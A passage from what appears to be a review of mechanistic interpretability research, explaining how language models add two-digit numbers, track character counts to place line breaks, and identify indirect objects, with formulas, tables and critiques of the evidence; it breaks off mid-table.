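| Diagonal band | The sum, such as any sum around 92 |
| Regularly spaced points | The last digits of both operands, such as 6 and 9 |

The plot covers the whole domain, so for two-digit sums it describes the feature's behaviour completely.

The plots showed that some labels based on text alone were wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had labeled one feature a detector of sums that end in 5, because the texts that activated it continued with such numbers. Its operand plot showed that it responds only when the operands end in 6 and 9. Both labels fit every text that activates the feature, since 6 + 9 ends in 5, so a researcher can tell them apart only by looking at pairs such as 7 + 8, where the sum ends in 5 but the feature stays inactive. Ameisen and colleagues also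 confused features of different precision, and sometimes couldn't tell whether a feature responded to few inputs or only seemed to because those inputs were common in the data. They expect labels to be even less reliable in areas such as refusals, where nobody can draw a complete plot.

The corrected label matters to the algorithm, because a feature can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the operands. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and activates if the total passes a threshold. If $f(a)$ is the contribution of the first operand and $g(b)$ that of the second, then

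$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)]$$

Suppose the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so that both totals on the left pass the threshold. Then at least one total on the right must pass it too, so the feature activates on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum isn't 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *parallelogram constraint*. *Lookup table features* get around it by adding an intermediate step. Each handles one combination, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, and a later feature for "ends in 5" collects their outputs.

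### Virtual weights and interference

Operand plots show what each feature responds to, but not which features feed into which others. An attribution graph shows these connections, but only for one prompt. To find connections that hold for every prompt, Ameisen and colleagues isolated the part of each edge that doesn't depend on the prompt.

A source feature $s$ can affect a target feature $t$ directly through the residual stream, through attention heads, or through other features. The direct route has a fixed strength, the virtual weight. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature writes to many layers, so the formula adds up everything that $s$ has written before $t$ reads the stream:

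$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features, $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ adds at layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the encoder vector of $t$, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. A table of all the virtual weights is a kind of wiring diagram for the substitute model.

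Most of this diagram is misleading because of *interference*. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles, and nearly every pair has some virtual weight between them. Some large weights connect features that are never active together, so these weights never affect what the model does. One feature in the 18-layer research model promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no clear relation to games.

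One remedy is to keep only the features that are active in a narrow domain. Another is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues define two versions, *expected residual attribution* (ERA) and a *target-weighted* form (TWERA):

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}, \qquad V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

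Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large sample of text, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average direct contribution of the source, counted only where the target is active. TWERA gives more weight to texts that activate the target strongly, because weak activations often have mixed meanings.

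For a small example, take four texts on which a target has activations 0, 1, 0 and 3, and consider four of the features connected to it:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activations on the four texts | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 0.5 | 0, 2, 0, 4 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Unrelated | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always active | 0.05 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Suppressing | −3 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 |

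For the related source, TWERA is (1 × 2 + 3 × 4) / (1 + 3) × 0.5 = 1.75, where 0.5 is the virtual weight. TWERA excludes the unrelated source, as intended, even though its virtual weight is four times as large. Ranking the game feature's connections by TWERA also removed many of the unrelated ones.

The other two rows illustrate problems that Ameisen and colleagues found with the method. The source that is always active ranks first despite its tiny virtual weight. Many extremely small virtual weights also had a high TWERA in the real data, so the ranking depends heavily on the activation statistics. The suppressing source is active only when the target is off, so it gets zero, like the unrelated source. It may be the reason the target is off, but a measure based on co-activation can't detect this.

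Both formulas also leave out everything that passes through attention heads. This is a serious gap for addition, because the operands are at earlier tokens and attention heads have to carry them to the "=" token. Virtual weights describe only what happens after that. Researchers could compute a similar weight for each possible head, but they would still miss paths through several heads in a row and still need to explain where each head attends.

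### The wiring for two-digit sums

For addition, Ameisen and colleagues restricted the analysis to a narrow domain by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. This keeps the negative weights between those features, which co-activation would hide. Their interactive map of the 18-layer model has 2,931 features.

Most of the remaining connections could be interpreted using the operand plots. Features that detect a single operand feed lookup table features, which feed features for properties of the sum, and these feed features for more precise properties. For instance, a feature for answers that end in 5 gets input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Many features also promote suitable answers directly. The feature for 6 + 9, for example, raises the logit of every number that ends in 5. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the last few layers.

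The same wiring diagram covers 47 + 18 and every other pair, so it is much more general than the trace of 36 + 59. However, it describes the transcoder rather than the model, and the interventions that support it cover only one sum. It also doesn't yet provide a rule that predicts the model's answer to each sum, including the wrong answers.

Addition was an unusually easy case. Ameisen and colleagues found global connections between features mostly "rather difficult to understand", which they attributed to interference and to the missing effects of attention. One of their few other successes was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they saw features for specific kinds of harm feeding into features for harmful requests in general.

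### Heuristics in single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion without a transcoder. They studied MLP neurons in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Their problems could include numbers with more than two digits, since Llama3-8B has a single token for every number up to 1,000. But they only sampled from this wider range, and they found and tested the circuit only on prompts that the model answered correctly.

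Activation patching on 100 prompts per operation identified a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks, with an average faithfulness of 0.96. In Llama3-8B, a simple classifier could recover the answer from the activations only at the last token, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onward. Nikankin and colleagues therefore looked at the neurons in the later layers and found that 200 per layer, about 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not important for any other operation.

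They then plotted each neuron's activity against the two operands. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68 = 158, this neuron and others that respond to different properties of the problem each add a little to the logit of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

To find out how general the pattern was, the researchers listed types of heuristic, such as "the answer is in a certain range" or "the first operand is even". A program compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts each heuristic should cover. Counting a 60% overlap as a match, it matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. The 91% figure warrants some caution because they wrote the list after looking at the neurons, and a 60% threshold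 leaves room for many exceptions.

The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on prompts covered by that heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. In a stricter test, Nikankin and colleagues used each prompt's operands and correct answer to predict which neurons should matter, then removed those neurons. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from other heuristics. So a description drawn from many inputs predicted which parts of the network individual prompts depend on.

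The heuristics account was less successful at explaining mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that the model fails when too few heuristics apply. But in a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more neurons with applicable heuristics on average. These neurons' total contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower in those cases.

They also examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during training, starting at step 23,000, when it could first do arithmetic well. Removing 25 heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. Pythia showed no late switch from memorising to a Fourier algorithm like the one Nanda and colleagues saw in a small network.

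### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They ran GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums, with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations across the numbers 0 to 360 had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The activations also had a part that grew steadily with the number. They combined these in one formula:

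$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}$$

The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations. Each number has a position on one line and on four circles, one for each period. With only one period, the points would form an ordinary helix, which combines a line with a single circle.

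They propose that the models add by rotation, using the Clock algorithm from modular addition on each circle. Take 36 + 59. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, and the shorter periods help to separate them, as extra frequencies do in modular addition.

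To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first operand and then patched in an approximation of the activation for the right one. They measured how far the logit of the right answer rose, at the layer with the strongest effect:

| What they patched in | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
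| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| A standard statistical summary (principal components) | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come merely from the formula's flexibility. But the helix doesn't fully describe how the model represents numbers. On integer division, for instance, it did worse than the statistical summary.

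Kantamneni and Tegmark also located the steps of the addition in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two operands to the last token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 produce a helix for $a + b$, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, they kept roughly 75% of the performance.

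They could not isolate how the MLP blocks turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a + b$, though they suspect that the models use the angle-addition identities. This is a large gap in the case for the Clock, because a helix for $a + b$ could also result from the Pizza algorithm or from a set of lookup tables, as long as the later layers represent the sum the same way as any other number. They acknowledge that the Clock might be one method among several, and that the helix for $a + b$ had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

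The peaks in the Fourier transform are weak evidence for the helix account by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks in every pretrained model they examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, but a linear classifier could not identify a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings better than chance. The helix account survives this objection because the patching results also support it.

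### Whether transcoders break up geometry

The helix doesn't appear in the attribution graph for 36 + 59. In their 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues use addition to illustrate how transcoders in general can "shatter" geometric structure. A transcoder is trained to preserve information with few active features, and its objective doesn't reward preserving the shape of the representation.

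Suppose a model places the ten possible last digits on a circle. A transcoder can give each digit its own feature and reconstruct every point exactly, but the list of ten features doesn't show that 6 is next to 7 or opposite 1. If the model adds 9 by rotating the circle, a graph for one prompt may contain only a feature for "6 and 9". Over many prompts, one rotation rule could appear as a hundred separate lookup-table entries, one for each pair of digits.

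Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for sparse autoencoders in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They found that concepts such as temperature, age and colour lie on curves or curved surfaces in Llama3.1-8B. An autoencoder could represent a curve with a small group of features that are all active along its whole length, or with a separate feature for each short stretch. The autoencoders combined both approaches, with many redundant features. An accurate reconstruction still preserves the shape, but the shape is rarely visible in any single feature. With artificial data, the researchers could recover the original shapes by grouping features according to which ones tend to be active together or exclude each other. They consider this method less reliable in real models, where some features respond to a mixture of things.

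So the criticism is fair as a description of what a graph shows, and it explains how a model could contain a helix that doesn't appear in its graphs. But the lookup table features aren't necessarily an artefact. Nikankin and colleagues found narrow heuristics in the models' own neurons, without using a transcoder. The parallelogram constraint also applies to any neuron that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, so a model built from such neurons needs some intermediate step. Neurons in Llama models can respond to combinations that the constraint rules out because they are *gated*, meaning that each one computes two sums of its inputs and multiplies one by a nonlinear function of the other.

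Many transcoder features may be neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Some features had encoder and decoder vectors that closely matched those of a single neuron. These features made up a small part of most dictionaries but around half of all feature activations in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP block's response to small input changes less closely. The neuron-like features would explain why features and neurons gave such similar accounts of addition. But the study didn't look at addition or at Claude, so we don't know which group the lookup table features belong to.

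### Periodic neurons and shared sums

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic in language models into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. *Arithmetic in the Wild* by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) reports the experiment that best reconciles the two camps, and describes individual neurons that fit both accounts.

Feucht and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, which does much of its addition in the MLP block of layer 18, at the last token. Using interchange interventions, they found that they could change the operands separately just before this block, and that the sum appeared just after it. They then found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block, that write to the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the block instead lowered it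 only to 86%.

As the sum increases, each of the 28 neurons switches on and off with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A single neuron can look like a heuristic, such as the one with period 2 that responds when both operands are even, but neurons with the same period work together. Each adds a vector to the same plane, and the total points, like a clock hand, to the remainder when the sum is divided by that period. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 5 add up to a vector that points to 2. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, the model shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the opposite parity.

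For this layer of this model, then, "heuristics" and "waves" describe the same neurons at two scales. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that some important features in their graphs, such as those for sums that begin with 9, have no natural description as waves.

The mechanism also works outside plain sums. When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching the sum from "6+8=" into other questions about months, which should make the model answer "February". At layer 18, this worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Patching in the other direction showed that the model often computes the right sum even when it gets the month wrong. For questions such as "twenty months after October", it had computed the correct total in 63% of the interventions.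 These are strong tests because they checked specific answers predicted from the account, on a task that wasn't used to find the 28 neurons.

Inferring a procedure from the shape of a representation can also be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B places the months on a circle but uses ordinary decimal addition, rather than rotating the circle as a small network trained on modular addition would. The circle for the answer doesn't appear at the last token until several layers later.

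The step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate is still only partly explained. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one sum from each operand and multiply the two sums, which is the kind of product the Clock requires. In plain addition, all 28 use both operands in both sums. When only the 28 neurons are kept, the model loses accuracy mostly on problems with two large operands, which suggests that the search missed some neurons with long periods. Feucht and colleagues caution against assuming that other models use the same mechanism.

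In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) extended the heuristics account by giving three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. They identified the important neurons separately for each format and found a small set common to all three. The models solved many problems in one format but failed them in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one repaired over 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction.

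Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use one circuit in different states. The percentage makes this result look more decisive than it is, because the shared neurons are in the later layers, where the model has already started to write the answer. Copying them may just copy the answer, in which case the repair would succeed even if the model had worked out the sum differently in the two formats.

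Solid evidence now supports some parts of the explanation of how Llama-3 and GPT-J add. Attention heads bring the operands to the last token, where a small share of the neurons in the middle and late MLP blocks compute the answer. Several partial results narrow down the answer at the same time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has a similar structure. Researchers agree less on how the models combine the operands, and none of these studies gives a rule that reproduces a model's right and wrong answers on all 10,000 sums.

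All of these results also depend on short numbers. Each operand and each answer is a single token, so the model produces 95 in one step. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder task, in which Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers and writes the answer one digit at a time from the left. The model therefore has to work out the carry into each digit before it has written the digits to the right.

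Wen and colleagues argue that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the quantity carried into the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 before rounding, and the carry is 1. In the last layer's activations, they found a cluster for each output digit, with the points inside each cluster arranged by carry. The model's mistakes lay mostly between clusters, where this quantity is close to a whole number. If the quantity is 0.98, a small error can turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1, which makes the output digit one too high.

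## Counting characters in a line: features that form a continuous curve

Most claims about language models can only be tested on a sample of inputs, unlike claims about two-digit sums. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line. Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that continues them has to predict the line breaks. The paper starts with an attribution graph for one prompt and develops an explanation meant to cover any line width.

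### The task and one trace

A person can see when a line is full, but the model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths. It also has to infer the width limit from earlier line breaks, since each break implies that the word before it fit and the word after it would not have.

Suppose a text has a limit of 50 characters per line and its current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum". If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word should be "tin".

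| | aluminum | tin |
|---|---|---|
| Width limit | 50 | 50 |
| Characters so far | 42 | 42 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
| Length of next word, with its space | 9 | 4 |
| Count if the word is added | 51 | 46 |
| Correct next token | line break | tin |

In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, features for the previous line's width and the current line's position feed into features for the distance to the limit. These combine with features for the planned word "aluminum" to activate a feature that promotes a line break. Two position features are active on the word "called", one for counts of about 35 to 55 and one for about 45 to 65. The ranges are approximate, since the count at "called" is 42, just outside the second range. Features for counts such as 10 or 120 aren't active on this prompt, so they don't appear in the graph.

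### Averaging by character count

To study other counts, Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. They labelled each token with its character count, the number of characters since the last line break, and averaged each feature's activation at each count. Of the 10 million crosscoder features, ten had average activations that rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. Each of the ten covers its own range of counts, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. For most counts, two neighbouring features are active.

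They then averaged the residual stream itself:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} x_t$$

Here $T_c$ is the set of tokens with count $c$, and $x_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$ in an early layer. Averaging over many texts mostly cancels whatever varies independently of the count, such as the topic, and gives 150 points, one for each count. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which points vary most. Six directions capture 95% of the variance among these points. In this six-dimensional space, the points form a continuous, twisting curve. In the first three dimensions, the curve looks like a helix, as in the helix account of numbers.

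The ten features are local pieces of this curve. Suppose one feature peaks at a count of 40 and the next at 55. A count of 45 activates both, the first more strongly, so their weighted sum lies between the two feature vectors, closer to the first. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced the curve closely using only the ten features, with slight kinks near the feature vectors. The features and the curve therefore describe the same representation, but the curve does so with one number, the count, instead of ten activations.

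Crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, so the pieces aren't arbitrary either. Some features did split, however. Three cover counts of about 20 to 45, but one responds more strongly on wide lines and another at positions close to the limit.

A linear formula could also predict the count from the residual stream, explaining 98.5% of the variance. The formula would work equally well whether the count lay along a straight line or along a curve that advances steadily in one direction while winding around in others. A straight line would represent 150 positions poorly, because it would need either very large activations at the far end or so little space between neighbours that they would be hard to tell apart. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A rippling curve in six dimensions is a compromise between these two options.

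### From token lengths to a line break

The model starts its count from the lengths of individual tokens, which its embeddings encode. Five attention heads in the first layer do most of the initial counting. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. A head adds a low estimate of the count while it attends to the break and a higher one afterward. Each estimate is roughly a number of tokens times the average token length, which is about four characters. For example, one head attends to the break for about four tokens, so its low estimate is about 16 characters. Each head also corrects for recent tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

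The heads switch at different points, and their outputs add up to the curve. The five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues report that attention affects the count four times as much as the MLP blocks do, so the analysis leaves those blocks out.

Next, the model compares the count with the line width, which it stores at the line-break token on a second curve. An attention head multiplies the vector at the current token by one fixed matrix and the vectors at earlier tokens by another, and attends most where the dot product of the results is largest. Before this multiplication, the directions for counts and widths are weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The matrices of certain *boundary heads* rotate the curves so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width, with a similarity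 of almost 1. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

This wouldn't work if the model stored both numbers on straight lines. The dot product would be proportional to count times width, which is larger for 100 characters on a 150-character line than for 49 characters on a 50-character line, even though the second line is almost full. With the curves, the same rotation works at every width. We have the most reason to think this part of the account is general, because the matrices are the same for every input.

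A single boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, since it responds similarly to both. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that others with different offsets must exist. Three heads together give a distinct output for each distance in the relevant range.

Late in the model, the number of characters remaining, $i$, and the length of the next token, $j$, vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits ($i \ge j$) from those where it doesn't. With 8 characters remaining, "tin" fits because its token length is 4, and "aluminum" doesn't because its token length is 9. Gurnee and colleagues tested this boundary on real data. Given one position that should be followed by a line break and one that shouldn't, the boundary would score the first higher 91% of the time. Some of the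 errors come from the model's imperfect guesses about the next word. The account doesn't explain how the model handles words of several tokens, or several likely next words of different lengths.

### Interventions and an illusion

An average by character count picks up anything that tends to change with the count, including things the model doesn't use for line breaks. For instance, the number of tokens since the last break also rises along the line. Testing whether the model uses the curve for line breaks therefore requires interventions.

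When Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's main directions from one early layer, the loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt by swapping one average for another:

$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They made this change at the last two tokens in three early layers. Altering only the six-dimensional part changed the model's line-breaking. A similar swap worked for the number of characters remaining. These swaps are the most specific evidence that the model uses the count, because they set the count to chosen values, but they cover only one prompt. The ablation covers many texts but can't show that the model treats one position on the curve as 42 characters and another as 60.

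Gurnee and colleagues also used the account to look for inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes, where it acts as a delimiter. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length diverted these heads' attention from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely next token. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and strings that diverted more attention tended to disrupt it more.

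This is good evidence for the account, because it led to an error that nobody would expect from the task alone. It also narrows the range of inputs the account covers, since "the model counts the characters after the last line break" is false for some lines that contain "@@".

### Choosing the variable first

To compute $\mu_c$, a researcher must already know which tokens to group together. Researchers can therefore use averaging to test a candidate variable, but not to find one.

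Gurnee and colleagues learned this after making little progress at first with patching and with probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from activations. They hadn't thought to separate the character count from the line width, and they trained some probes to read a mixture of token position and width. They also didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks, and they looked for straight lines rather than curves.

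The attribution graph gave the researchers better candidates, such as a feature for "the previous line was 40–60 characters long". But they still had dozens of features that all seemed vaguely about line breaks, and reading example texts didn't show how they differed. The differences became clear only when the researchers averaged the features' activations over text with controlled widths. They got their hypothesis from the single-input trace and used the averages to turn it into a general description.

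Without a known variable to average by, researchers have only the separate features. These may describe the computation accurately but in a needlessly complicated way, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". Their own account has this problem in the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as how the model settles on "aluminum", for which they have features but no curve. They describe their success with counting as an existence proof, not a general recipe.

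### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the analysis on models with public weights, using text wrapped at 150 characters. Several Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models had similar curves, mostly in three dimensions rather than six, and the signal usually peaked in somewhat later layers than in Claude. Size didn't determine which models could do the task, since Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of line breaks and the much larger GPT-2-XL only 19.7%. Automatic labels for the position features often sounded plausible but missed what the features did. T-Tech ran no interventions, so these results show only that the information is present.

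Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added interventions on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Removing the three main directions of the curve greatly increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random directions had little effect. They then trained a small set of extra weights to pull the activations towards a perfect helix, without training on the model's outputs. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6.

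The next test weakens this evidence for the helix. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from changes outside the three directions they had targeted. The model does use the curve, but the curve's precision doesn't explain how accurately the model breaks lines.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) finds the comparison between two curves in other tasks too. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was asked for sentences with a given number of words, three attention heads in one layer compared the current position with the target length, using aligned curves like those in Claude. The model used the same kind of information when it had to infer a length. After two random strings of equal length, it predicted that a third would match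 them. Copying in activations from the ends of shorter strings made it predict an earlier end for the third string, close to the shorter length.

Dunefsky and colleagues then built probes from the heads' outputs and ran them on thousands of unlabelled texts. The probes responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells. This is a promising way to find a mechanism's input domain instead of guessing it. However, the team picked these examples by hand from the strongest responses, and didn't test whether the model depends on the heads for most of the examples.

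### What a curve's shape can show

A smooth curve by itself is weak evidence of an algorithm, as are the Fourier peaks in number representations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found a circle of months and a rippling curve of years in simple word embeddings, which are built only from how often words occur near each other. They proved that such shapes follow if the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the distance between them in time. The circle of months remained after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one that explains a spherical arrangement of stars and planets. These proofs don't apply directly to character counts, which aren't words, but they show that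 a model can have an orderly curve without doing arithmetic on it.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) also warns that principal component analysis can produce "phantom oscillations" from data that merely vary smoothly. In three of T-Tech's stronger models, the curve made one full turn about every 155 characters, and the averages covered lines of up to 150 characters, so the number of turns may partly reflect the range of counts analyzed. This objection doesn't affect the ablations and swaps, which don't depend on the curve being a true helix.

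### Searching for curves without a known variable

Bhalla and colleagues searched for such curves automatically in Llama-3.1-8B with their method, which groups features that are active together or exclude each other, after allowing for how common each feature is. It recovered known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one they hadn't been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the similarity of their decoder vectors didn't work, because the vectors for neighbouring pieces of a curve can point in quite different directions. They call their method a workaround, and say the word "manifold", the mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, partly expresses a hope about what these structures are.

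A newer approach groups features during training. As Goodfire explains, a *block-sparse featurizer* sorts its features into blocks and limits how many blocks are active, so one block can describe a whole curve or surface. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies this to images and shows that moving across one block's surface changes a generated picture from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. A person still has to work out what each block represents.

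Finding the curves is also "only half the battle", as Goodfire puts it, because researchers still have to find the operations that act on them. For line-breaking, the central operation was the rotation by the boundary heads, and Gurnee and colleagues found the first of those heads through the attribution graph for a single prompt.

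## Choosing the right name in a sentence: one circuit or several

Researchers can sort inputs by a number when a task involves character counts or sums. Most language tasks have no such number, so researchers often average over many sentences that pose the same problem. The best-studied example is *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Sutter and colleagues used this task when they fitted an algorithm to untrained models.

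In 2022, one team averaged over sentence templates and found a single circuit for this task in the small model GPT-2, but another team traced prompts one at a time in 2026 and concluded that there was no single circuit.

### A circuit from averages

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the *logit difference*, the right name's logit minus the other name's, which averaged 3.56. The right name had the higher logit of the two in 99.3% of prompts. This comparison ignores all other words, and the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test-bed and reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.

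To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen paths. The replacement came from a prompt with the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logit difference, then for heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input. At each step they averaged the effects over many prompts from all the templates. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

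| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use the previous token heads to find the first "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry information about the repeated name to the last token, so that the name movers avoid it |
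| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The proposed algorithm has three steps: find all the names (Mary, John, John), remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains.

Several experiments support these roles. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name's logit was among the five highest in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals to the name movers. The *token signal* identifies the repeated name, and the *position signal*, which had the larger effect, identifies where that name first appeared.

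The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when everything outside it was mean-ablated. But it failed a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The logit differences stayed close when the removed heads were random sets or whole groups. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences up to 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore leaves out parts that the model can use. It also explains little of what the MLP blocks do, although the model can't do the task when all of them after the first are removed.

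### Sentences that break the algorithm

If both names occur twice, the algorithm removes both and has nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues tested this case by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives the gift. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. This supports the claim that the model detects repeated names, but the algorithm doesn't explain why the model still preferred the right name in the other 77% of prompts where both names were repeated.

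Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the isolated circuit on similar prompts. One set added "Mary was happy" before the last clause, and another also added "Mary sat on a bench". They measured the average logit difference over 200 prompts of each kind:

| Occurrences of the right name | Full model | 2022 circuit | Circuit divided by model |
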